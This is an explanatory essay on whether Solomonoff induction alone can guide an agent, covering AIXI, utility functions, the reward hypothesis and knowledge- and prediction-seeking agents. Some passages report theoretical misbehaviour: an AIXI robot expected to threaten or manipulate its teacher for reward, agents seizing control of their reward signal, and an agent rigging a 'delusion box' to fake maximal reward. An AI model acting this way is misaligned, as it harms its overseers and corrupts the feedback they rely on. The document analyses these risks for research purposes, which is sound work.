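# Can Solomonoff Induction Guide an Agent Without a Reward Signal?

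## Universal prediction, and where AIXI adds a reward

Solomonoff induction is, in theory, an ideal method of prediction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of some data, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted mixture of them all. The question is whether an agent that could predict this way would need anything else to know what to do.

Ray Solomonoff published his method of induction in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, by adding a reward signal, a number that arrives with each observation. The agent maximises the sum of these numbers. Other theorists have since proposed agents without a reward signal. Some would aim for correct predictions or knowledge, while others would continue a pattern of behaviour or infer someone's goals from it. To judge whether any of these agents can work by induction alone, one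 has to know what induction provides and where AIXI uses the reward.

### Weighing every program

Suppose bits arrive one at a time and the task is to give a probability for the next one. A hypothesis about the sequence is a program for a fixed universal computer $U$, the reference machine. The program runs and prints bits, perhaps without end. Now feed $U$ coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit of length halves its chance. The universal prior, $M$, gives a string $x$ the probability that coin flips produce a program whose output begins with $x$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as

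$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, those that would stop printing $x$ if one cut bits off their end, so that nothing counts twice. To predict, divide: the probability of the next bit $x_t$ after the earlier bits $x_{<t}$ is $M(x_{1:t})/M(x_{<t})$.

Four programs are enough to follow the arithmetic. The lengths here are fictitious.

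| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | 000000… |
| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | 010101… |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 010010… |
| D | 4 bits | 1/16 | 01, then nothing more |

All four programs print 0 first, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1. For the second bit, A prints 0 with weight 4, while B, C and D print 1 with a combined weight of 4, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. Suppose the second bit is 1. This permanently eliminates A. For the third bit, B and C print 0 with a combined weight of 3, while D keeps computing without printing anything. The mixture therefore gives 0 a probability of 3/4 and leaves the other 1/4 unassigned. Suppose the third bit is 0, which eliminates D. For the fourth bit, B prints 1 with weight 2 and C prints 0 with weight 1, so 1 is twice as likely as 0. If the fourth bit is 1, only B remains.

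In the full mixture, B would never be the only program consistent with the data. Infinitely many longer programs print 0101 and then continue differently, and each keeps its small weight until the data contradict it.

With deterministic programs like these, learning is elimination. Noisy sources are easier to see in another form of the universal prior, equal to the one above up to a constant factor:

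$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Each $\nu$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to strings, and a program can at least approximate those probabilities from below. $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. By Bayes' theorem, the weight of $\nu$ after data $x$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)/M(x)$. Suppose the shortest program for "fair coin" is 2 bits long and the shortest for "strict alternation" is 3. The odds start at two to one for the coin. Each alternating bit halves the coin's weight relative to alternation's, so after 0101 the odds are eight to one for alternation.

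Programs like D, which print $x$ and then nothing more, are the reason that $M$ is not quite a probability distribution. They make $M(x0)+M(x1)$ smaller than $M(x)$. A probability assignment that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. These programs can't be excluded in advance because no algorithm can identify them all. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes two ways to interpret the missing probability. It can be a real chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means a chance of death. Or it can represent ignorance, a defect of the predictor that leaves this share of probability unspecified. A forecaster can rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and the error bounds below hold either way, but the choice of interpretation matters for an agent with something to lose.

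### What the mixture guarantees

Nearly everything good about $M$ follows from one line. Strike out every term of the mixture except the one for the true source, $\mu$, and what remains is a lower limit:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. It is easiest to understand through log loss, the penalty of $-\log p$ for giving probability $p$ to what happened. On any string, the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of the true source by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. In the example, the four observed bits had probabilities of 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/4, so the total log loss is 2 bits, which is less than the 3-bit length of program B.

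From there a bound on prediction errors is two steps away. The expected excess log loss at any one step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the mixture's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. For binary sequences this divergence is never less than twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 0. Add up over all steps, apply dominance, and the result is Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978:

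$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives the general bound, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln w^{-1}$ for a true source of weight $w$. Substituting $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$ yields the line above. If one starts from coin-flip programs, the bound gains an additive constant.

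The left side sums over an infinite future, but the right side is a fixed number. If the shortest program for the true source is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, the squared errors add up to at most about 34.7 in expectation. The expected number of steps on which $M$ is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,470. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, gives a corresponding bound for wrong guesses. If someone who knows the true source and always guesses the likelier bit makes a million mistakes because of noise, someone who uses the universal prior for the same 100-bit source makes at most about 16,700 more, ignoring small constants.

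The theorem requires a computable source, and its bound limits the total error without determining when the errors occur. For example, a sequence might alternate between 0 and 1 for a million bits and then turn to all zeros. Its program is about twenty bits longer than the program for plain alternation, because it must specify when the change occurs. $M$ will predict alternation with near certainty until the change, and the resulting error is allowed because the longer program makes the bound larger.

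Solomonoff induction is not computable. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints $x$, but we never know how much weight is still to come. No computable predictor can fully replace it either. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that always continues with the bit the predictor finds less likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor gives its first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of their true probability. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* contains the formal result that no semimeasure we can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all the computable measures.

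$M$ also depends on the reference machine. A program for one machine runs on another if an interpreter is placed in front of it, so complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter. The difference doesn't grow with the data, but it can be large. An interpreter of 200 bits raises the limit from 34.7 to 104. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that every string, however intricate, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They assume a "natural" machine without such biases, but concede that the term has no rigorous definition. This dependence on the machine is tolerable for prediction because the bound is finite on every machine.

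### The loop of actions and observations

So far the predictor takes no actions. Hutter separates passive problems, in which the system's output doesn't affect what comes next, from active ones, in which it does. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is passive, since the choice doesn't change the weather. Chess and medical treatment are active, since a bad move can lose the game and a wrong treatment can kill the patient. In his account, passive problems reduce to induction and active ones do not. One reason is that an active system's choices also affect which data it will see.

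The usual model of an active problem is a loop. At step $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action or to probabilities of actions. In AIXI's version, each observation comes with a numerical reward $r_k$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

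AIXI has a lifetime of $m$ steps and picks its action at step $k$ by one formula, here in the form that appears in Hutter (2012), *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;\big[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

**The universal mixture** is the last sum. It is Solomonoff's construction, except that each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Programs whose output doesn't match the history drop out, as A, C and D did above. Actions are inputs to every hypothesis, so the mixture assigns them no probability, and choosing one gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

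**The planning** is the alternating series of maxima and sums on the left. For each action it could take now, the agent averages over what the environment might return, assumes it will then take the best next action given that result, averages again, and so on to the end of its life. Chess programs search a tree of moves in a similar way, but they assume the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

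**The reward sum**, the bracket in the middle, is the total reward from now to the end. AIXI plans by averaging and maximising this total.

In a simple example, an agent has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Two programs for the right lever remain consistent with what the agent has seen. In the shorter program, the lever never gives a reward, and in the other, which is one bit longer, it always gives 1. The programs are therefore weighted two to one, and the right lever has a 1/3 probability of giving a reward. With one step left, the agent pulls left, because the expected reward is 1/2 rather than 1/3. With three steps left, pulling left every time gives 1.5. If the agent pulls right first, it can get 3 in total if the lever gives rewards, or switch to the left lever after the first pull and get 1 if it doesn't. The expected total is $\tfrac13\cdot 3+\tfrac23\cdot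 1$, or about 1.67, so the agent pulls right. It explores without a separate curiosity bonus because its planning includes what the first pull would reveal, valued only by how much that information increases expected later rewards.

### What the bracket does

If the bracketed reward term is zero for every history, the mixture still predicts as well as before, and the planning can still trace every consequence of every action. But every action scores zero, so the formula gives no basis for choosing one over another. AIXI's aims come entirely from the bracketed term. Even prediction, which its central component does best, becomes an aim for AIXI only if someone rewards it for correct forecasts. Even then, as Hutter remarks in the 2012 paper, the proofs of how well AIXI would predict are so far weak and limited, unlike those for the passive predictor it contains.

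A nonzero constant in the bracket can make the agent prefer some actions to others. With ordinary probabilities it would leave the agent as indifferent as zero does, but the mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can sum to less than 1, and Hutter observed in 2000 that the missing probability depends on the action. If every complete history earned a reward of 1, the agent would favour the actions after which the fewest programs stop producing output. If every history earned −1, it would favour the opposite. If the missing probability is read as the chance of death, the first agent tries to survive and the second tries to die, although both make the same predictions and are indifferent among all the histories that reach their last step.

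In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the best action depends on how the agent interprets the leak. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the environment's output stops instead. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Under the standard formula, which counts no reward after a stop, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. A forecaster might instead rescale the probabilities so that the lost half goes back to the outcomes in which life continues, which makes always taking action 2 worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the leak in Solomonoff's mixture tends to match a real chance of death. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero of the reward scale and the value of an interrupted history before the agent can act, since the data will not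 determine them.

Hutter presented AIXI as a formal solution to the problem of an unknown goal as well as an unknown environment, and a defender of induction could cite this with some justification. The reward comes in through the agent's input, so the hypotheses in the mixture also predict rewards, and AIXI can learn from experience that winning at chess brings reward and losing doesn't. Nobody has to write the rules of the task into it. But this teaches AIXI only which events bring reward. The aim of maximising reward is part of the formula, not a hypothesis in the mixture, so it has no weight that an observation could raise or lower.

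Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines the state of its battery and body with praise or punishment from a teacher. He lists manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among the behaviours to expect. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this sort of conduct for agents with many different final goals. Better induction would help the robot predict how teachers respond to threats, but it would not stop the robot from making them.

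Adding actions also weakens the guarantees that come with a universal prior. A badly chosen reference machine adds only a finite amount of error to a predictor, but it can permanently impair an agent's behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but warns that, under some universal priors, it never comes to act optimally. Suppose the prior puts most of its weight on worlds in which any departure from one fixed routine means zero reward forever after. AIXI keeps to the routine, so it never observes what would happen if it departed from it. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that such dogmatic priors can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to these agents, reports this result alongside the positive ones. The result is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because convergence holds only along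 the path that the agent actually takes.

### Reward in recent work on universal agents

Current work in this tradition still takes the reward as given. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, and defines an environment as a set of dynamics together with a function that assigns a reward to each change of state and action. The paper's claim that AIXI is optimal would have no meaning without this reward function, because "optimal" here means that no agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

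They also argue that a large model trained to minimise log loss over huge amounts of text is a bounded approximation of universal prediction. They suggest that, following AIXI, such a predictor can be turned into a general agent by adding explicit planning and decision-making. Besides prediction and search, the agent needs a standard for ranking what the search finds, and in Genewein and colleagues' account the environment already contains that standard.

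Another agent, AIQI, depends on reward even more deeply than AIXI does. Until recently, every agent with a proof of optimality in this general setting, including AIXI, kept a model of its environment and planned with it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, which has no such model and does not plan. At each step the environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIQI then uses universal induction to predict, from the history, the return that would follow each candidate action. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally picks one at random. Since a return is known only after its rewards have arrived, the predictor learns from returns recorded at intervals long enough for that to happen.

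Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run, assuming that the true pattern of returns is among the predictor's hypotheses. AIQI uses induction only to predict returns, so without rewards it would have nothing to predict, whereas AIXI would still have an excellent model of the world that might have another use.

Wyeth and Hutter's paper is the exception among recent ones. They object that AIXI covers only agents that "maximize an external reward signal", and they replace the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula with a utility function. This can be any function that assigns a value to whole histories, subject to a continuity condition, and the value need not come through the agent's input. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. Part of their motive is safety, since an agent that maximises an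 external signal arguably has reason to seize control of that signal, whoever administers it. They hope for a utility function that a user can specify instead, so this version of AIXI needs no reward signal but still needs the user to give it a goal.

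## Why the same predictions can support opposite actions

Wyeth and Hutter replaced AIXI's reward signal with a utility function. A defender of pure induction could reply that no replacement was needed, because an agent that foresees the consequences of every action already has all it needs to act well. Whether this is right depends on how much we expect induction to determine.

### Three things "complete" could mean

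The claim that Solomonoff induction is a complete basis for an agent can mean three things. The weakest version is that induction determines what to believe, since the universal prior fixes how likely each future observation is, given a history. This version holds up fairly well, although someone must still choose a reference machine and decide how to interpret the missing probability. A stronger version is that induction also determines which action to take, and the strongest is that it determines which goals are worth having.

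Knowing what to do is different from knowing which ends are worth pursuing, and an agent can have either without the other. An apprentice who copies a master's every movement knows what to do next without knowing what the work is for. A doctor may be certain that health is worth having and still not know which drug to prescribe.

Proposals that do without reward make different claims. Prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents rest on the claim about action, because their designers use the agent's own probabilities to build the standard for choosing actions. Saying that knowledge is a better aim than reward adds a claim about ends. Universal imitation needs only the claim about action, since any ends involved belong to whoever produced the pattern being imitated. Proposals to infer ends from behaviour use simplicity to work out what someone wants. This produces a belief about that person's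 ends, which bears on which ends are worth having only if the agent should also adopt them.

### From probabilities to a choice

The argument that induction leaves a gap between belief and action is short:

1. The universal prior gives the probability of each observation, given the agent's actions.
2. These probabilities do not rank the actions.
3. To choose an action, an agent needs a ranking of actions or some other rule for picking one.
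4. So an agent needs something besides the universal prior.

The opening premise is accurate for the mixture inside AIXI, which takes actions as given. But Solomonoff's original prior works on any string. Given a record of alternating actions and observations, it also assigns probabilities to the next action, and an agent could act on those probabilities, as in universal imitation.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to maximise reward), puts large language models in this category. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that the next token, or piece of text, is what the model should say, not how the world will respond. On this view, the premise is false of language models because they predict their own next action.

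Even so, a probability for each action doesn't select one. Suppose that, given the record, "left" has a probability of 0.7 and "right" has a probability of 0.3. An agent that samples from these probabilities will turn right three times in ten on average, while an agent that always takes the likelier action will never turn right. Predicting actions brings an agent closer to choosing one, but someone still has to decide which rule it follows.

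An agent needs a ranking or a rule to choose an action. An agent that flips a coin, or always takes the first action on its list, is following a rule, although a poor one. Aslanides lets agents break ties at random, so an agent whose utility function was zero everywhere would still act. The universal prior must therefore be combined with a ranking or a rule, but it doesn't follow that this has to be a reward, come from a human, or be any good.

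The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that probabilities of observations do not rank actions. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same claim about prediction and unsupervised learning in general, saying that these may help an agent understand its experience but "do not provide a principle for action selection". An obvious objection is that an agent could rank actions by some measure of the probabilities that come with them, such as how predictable each action's results are or how much the agent would learn from it.

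### Three levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of three levers, once. Lever L always shows 0. Lever R shows the result of tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair. Lever N always shows the same number, which the agent considers equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Lever | Chance of a correct prediction | Entropy of the result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
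| R | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| N | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy of the result is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the possible results, and measures how uncertain the agent is about what the lever will show. The expected information gain is how much a pull reduces, on average, the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Before pulling N, the agent has two hypotheses with a probability of 1/2 each, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the pull removes all of it. After pulling R, the agent knows how this toss came out but has learned nothing about how any of the levers work.

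Aslanides derives a formula that separates these cases:

$$\text{expected information gain}=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the current weight of hypothesis $\nu$, $\xi$ is the mixture of all the hypotheses, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of $\nu$ and $\xi$. For N, each hypothesis gives the result it predicts a probability of 1, while the mixture gives that result 1/2, so the divergence is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. For R, every hypothesis gives the same 1/2 as the mixture, so the divergence is zero. Both levers are equally unpredictable, but only N's unpredictability comes from ignorance that a pull could remove.

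An agent that ranks actions by the chance of a correct prediction pulls L. One that ranks them by expected information gain pulls N, and one that ranks them by entropy is indifferent between R and N. All three agents use the same probabilities. So the objection is right that an agent can rank actions by the probabilities alone, but it can do so in several ways, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one.

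The agents' choices differ more over repeated pulls. After one pull of N, its later results are certain, so the agent that ranks by entropy goes to R and can keep pulling it forever, getting 1 bit of entropy per pull. The agent that ranks by information then has nothing more to learn from any lever. The agent that ranks by correct predictions had no reason to try N. Ten pulls of L give it ten correct predictions, while ten pulls of N would give it 9.5 on average, because it would have to guess the first result.

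Other objectives are unrelated to prediction. If a user values 1s and there are two pulls, the best plan is to pull N first, then pull N again if it shows 1 or R if it doesn't. This gives 1.25 ones on average, compared with 1 from pulling R twice. If the user values 0s, the best plan is to pull L twice.

More evidence wouldn't reduce the disagreement between these agents. Suppose they all learn that N is stuck on 1, which resolves their only uncertainty about how the levers work. The agent that ranks by correct predictions is now indifferent between L and N. The one that ranks by entropy chooses R, and the one that ranks by information has no preference. The user who values 1s wants N, and the user who values 0s still wants L.

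Aslanides's software separates prediction from planning, with one component that keeps the weights of the hypotheses and another that plans ahead. Some of his agents differ by a single line of code, and he can turn a reward-maximising agent into a knowledge-seeking one by replacing its utility function.

### Is log loss already an objective?

A defender of induction might suggest that the agent aim for low log loss, since Solomonoff induction already has this as its own standard for good prediction. Dominance guarantees that the universal prior's total log loss is nearly as low as that of the true source.

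An objective is any standard for choosing an agent's actions. A utility function is one way to state an objective, and the sum of the numbers in a reward signal is one possible utility function. Log loss is a penalty on a forecast, and whether it is also an objective depends on what the agent may change to lower it.

Suppose that after action $a$ the results have true probabilities $p_a$, and that the agent forecasts them with probabilities $q$. Its expected log loss has two parts:

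$$\mathbf{E}\big[-\log_2 q\big]=H(p_a)+\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,q)$$

The divergence on the right is the loss due to a bad forecast, and the entropy $H(p_a)$ is the loss due to an unpredictable world. If an agent at lever R gives 0 a probability of 3/4, its expected loss is about 1.21 bits. Correcting the forecast to 1/2 removes 0.21 bits. The other bit remains however well the agent predicts, because the coin is fair, so the agent has to move to lever L to remove it.

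Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns the divergence between a predictor's forecasts and the true probabilities. A predictor that stays at R forever, forecasting 1/2 and losing 1 bit per toss, is perfect by that standard. The theorem doesn't imply that the predictor should look for a lever whose results are easier to predict. An agent that tries to reduce the entropy is a prediction-seeking agent, and its designer has chosen to use a score for forecasts as a reason to change the world.

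An agent could equally well maximise log loss. Aslanides describes one whose utility at each step is the log loss itself, $-\log \xi(e)$, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability that its mixture gave to the input $e$ that arrived. This agent prefers R or N to L for the same reason that a loss-minimising agent prefers L. Both agents can make the same forecasts and update them by Bayes' theorem. They differ only in whether a surprise counts for or against an action, and the definition of log loss doesn't determine which, because log loss is meant for comparing forecasts of the same events.

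Sutton and Patel disagree over a practical version of this question, which is whether large language models have a goal. Patel suggests that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answers that this is "not a goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Patel concedes that it isn't a goal about the external world, and Sutton won't call it a substantive goal.

Sutton's reason holds when the data are fixed, as when a model trains on existing text, since the model can then only improve its forecasts. It no longer applies once people read a system's output and respond to it, because the output then affects what the system will have to predict. Accurate prediction could then serve as a goal that changes the world, but only in a system that chooses its outputs to make its predictions accurate. Training on fixed text doesn't show that a model does this.

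Sutton also argues that language models don't really predict what will happen, because an unexpected reply does not change them. Patel objects that a model can forecast a user's reply if asked, and can change course in the middle of a problem. Either way, Sutton's complaint doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which reweights its hypotheses after every observation. It would satisfy his demand that an agent learn from what happens to it, but it would still have no goal.

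Sutton's own design for an agent separates prediction from reward. Its world model predicts what will follow each action, and the agent learns this model from what it sees happen rather than from reward. Reward then makes some outcomes better than others. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary". It could be winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel. He would like part of the reward to come from a growing understanding of the environment, which would make knowledge one of the agent's goals, but only because the designer added it.

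### What reward can and cannot express

If prediction doesn't supply an objective, reward is the usual candidate. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. If so, an agent with a reward signal could pursue any goal, and other kinds of objective would add little.

Silver, Sutton and their colleagues hypothesise instead that maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. In one of their examples, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting corporation. They expect intelligence to be quite robust to the choice of reward, since many rewards would require similar abilities.

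A pebble collector and a kitchen-cleaning robot would both need an accurate model of the world, and in the same world their models could be much alike. Nobody could then tell from the model alone whether its owner wanted pebbles or clean dishes. This counts against the idea that induction could settle which goals are worth having, because predictions that are useful for every goal give little reason to choose one over another.

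Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligence. He argues that it can't explain activities such as learning, language and imitation, and he traces the idea to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested maximiser of economic theory. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides on Silver and colleagues' paper, is milder and offers "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better slogan. Neither criticism supports using induction alone to guide action, because one can doubt that reward explains intelligence without believing that prediction alone tells an agent what to do, and the McGill slogan keeps goals as a separate ingredient.

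Sutton claims more broadly that reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference relation over histories, or over gambles in which chance decides the history, and determines precisely which of these relations a reward can represent.

Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it also prefers $A$ to $C$. If it prefers $A$ to $B$, it also prefers a gamble that might yield $A$ to the same gamble with $B$ in place of $A$. Finally, if it ranks $B$ between $A$ and $C$, it finds some gamble between $A$ and $C$ exactly as good as $B$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$.

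With these axioms alone, one can already define a reward. The reward for a new step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a reward that depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the agent's preference between them by some factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. They prove that a reward of the usual kind exists if and only if all five axioms hold. The utility of a history then unrolls into rewards, one step at a time:

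$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Some goals that sound sensible break these rules. Suppose an agent has to press different buttons in two rooms, in either order. If it pressed the left button in the first room, it should press the right one in the second, and if it pressed the right one first, it should then press the left. The earlier step reverses the preference about the later one, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. A utility function over whole histories can express this goal, unlike a reward that depends only on the latest step.

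Goals with constraints can violate the expected utility axioms. For example, a taxi company might want the highest expected fares among plans whose expected safety score is at least zero. Plan $A$ earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan $B$ earns 2 with a score of −1. The company prefers $A$, because $B$ isn't allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi carries out its plan or stays in the garage, where it earns nothing and scores +1 for safety. The expected fares and safety score are then 1/2 and 1/2 with $A$, and 1 and 0 with $B$. Both gambles are allowed, so the company now prefers the one with $B$. The axioms rule out this reversal, because the same coin toss was added to both options.

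Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems of this sort do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could equally conclude that that notion is too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from such results that anyone who represents a goal with a reward signal should know which goals cannot be represented this way.

One can rescue the reward hypothesis by making it trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a fixed policy, with one action for each state, a suitable reward always exists, such as +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it doesn't. But to write down this reward, one must already know what the agent should do. We therefore can't treat the fact that an agent can be described as maximising some reward as evidence that a reward guided it. Silver and colleagues accept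 this point and say that their hypothesis is meant to be much stronger.

In Bowling and colleagues' framework, a policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories, and a preference relation ranks these distributions. They define goals without reference to the environment. With a perfect predictor, we could know the distribution each policy would lead to, but we would still need the preference relation to compare them. Their algorithm also constructs the reward from this relation, so the reward only restates a preference that somebody already had.

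### Utility without a reward signal

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI is built for objectives that a reward signal handles badly. They remark that theorems connecting preferences to rewards typically make Markov assumptions, which treat the latest state as all that matters, and that these don't apply to their setting. An agent that has to cope with every computable environment can't assume that its distant past is irrelevant. So their utility function $u$ takes in the whole history, even one that stops early. For each policy $\pi$, the universal mixture $\xi$ determines a probability distribution $P_{\xi^\pi}$ over these histories. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

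$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\int u\;dP_{\xi^\pi}$$

This covers the two-room goal, and it covers knowledge-seeking agents, whose utility depends on what their own hypotheses predicted.

Some ways of valuing histories, however, leave an agent with no best policy, even if it knows exactly how its environment works and how much every history is worth. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button, and only the first press counts. Pressing at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, so a press at step 2 is worth 0.5 and a press at step 100 is worth 0.99. Pressing one step later is always worth more, but never pressing is worth nothing.

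Their continuity condition excludes such cases by requiring that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. The button example violates this condition, because a history with no press is worth 0, while one that matches it for a million steps and then has a press is worth almost 1. Without the condition, the user would also have to supply a rule for when to stop waiting, so even a complete ranking of outcomes isn't always enough to act on.

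In the integral, the universal mixture determines the agent's beliefs, $P$, while the user chooses its goal, $u$. If a utility function $u$ meets the condition and $c$ is at least as large as its highest value, then $c-u$ meets the condition too. Because the probabilities of all histories, including those that stop early, add up to one, the expected value of $c-u$ under any policy is $c$ minus the expected value of $u$. Replacing $u$ with $c-u$ therefore reverses every comparison between policies. The best policy for an agent that maximises $u$ is the worst for one that maximises $c-u$, even though both agents assign the same probability to every observation after every action.

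Prediction alone therefore cannot rank actions in Wyeth and Hutter's framework. Most utility functions depend on something besides the agent's own probabilities, such as pebbles or clean dishes, but a few depend only on those probabilities. A defender of induction could still reply that one of these few may deserve special treatment. The three levers show that these few can disagree, so the defender would have to argue for a particular one. For an agent built to predict, the accuracy of its own predictions might seem the obvious choice.

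## Making correct prediction the goal

An agent that predicts with the universal prior already compares each forecast with what it then observes, so its designer could have it maximise the number of correct forecasts. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what such an agent would do if it could tamper with its own observations. They compared it with agents that pursue reward, a fixed goal or knowledge.

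### Four agents with one planner

All four agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and in how much each future step counts.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number of coming steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | All, each half as much as the one before |
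| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, 0 if not | A fixed number of coming steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

The prediction-seeking agent predicts the single observation that its prior makes most probable, and its score depends only on whether that prediction is correct. Its own probabilities therefore determine both what it expects and what it counts as success. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers improbable histories because they rule out more of the environments it considers possible, although there are other ways to measure knowledge.

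Ring and Orseau also define an optimal version of each agent, which plans with the true environment instead of a prior. The optimal prediction-seeker still uses the prior to make its forecasts. Some of their arguments cover only these optimal versions. They expect the learning agents to eventually behave the same way, but do not prove it.

### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. A crude example is a photograph that a robot holds in front of its own camera. In the formal version, one part of each action goes to the world outside the box, and the other part is a program that the box runs on whatever comes back. The agent sees only the program's output. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged.

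The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability $P$ that a box exists, and that it would earn $\bar r$ per step on average by leaving the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes a full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

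$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\quad\text{which means}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. If it averages 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Both estimates favour leaving the box alone, so the agent may well switch earlier. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sure enough of the box, so their argument covers what an agent does with a box but not whether it would discover one.

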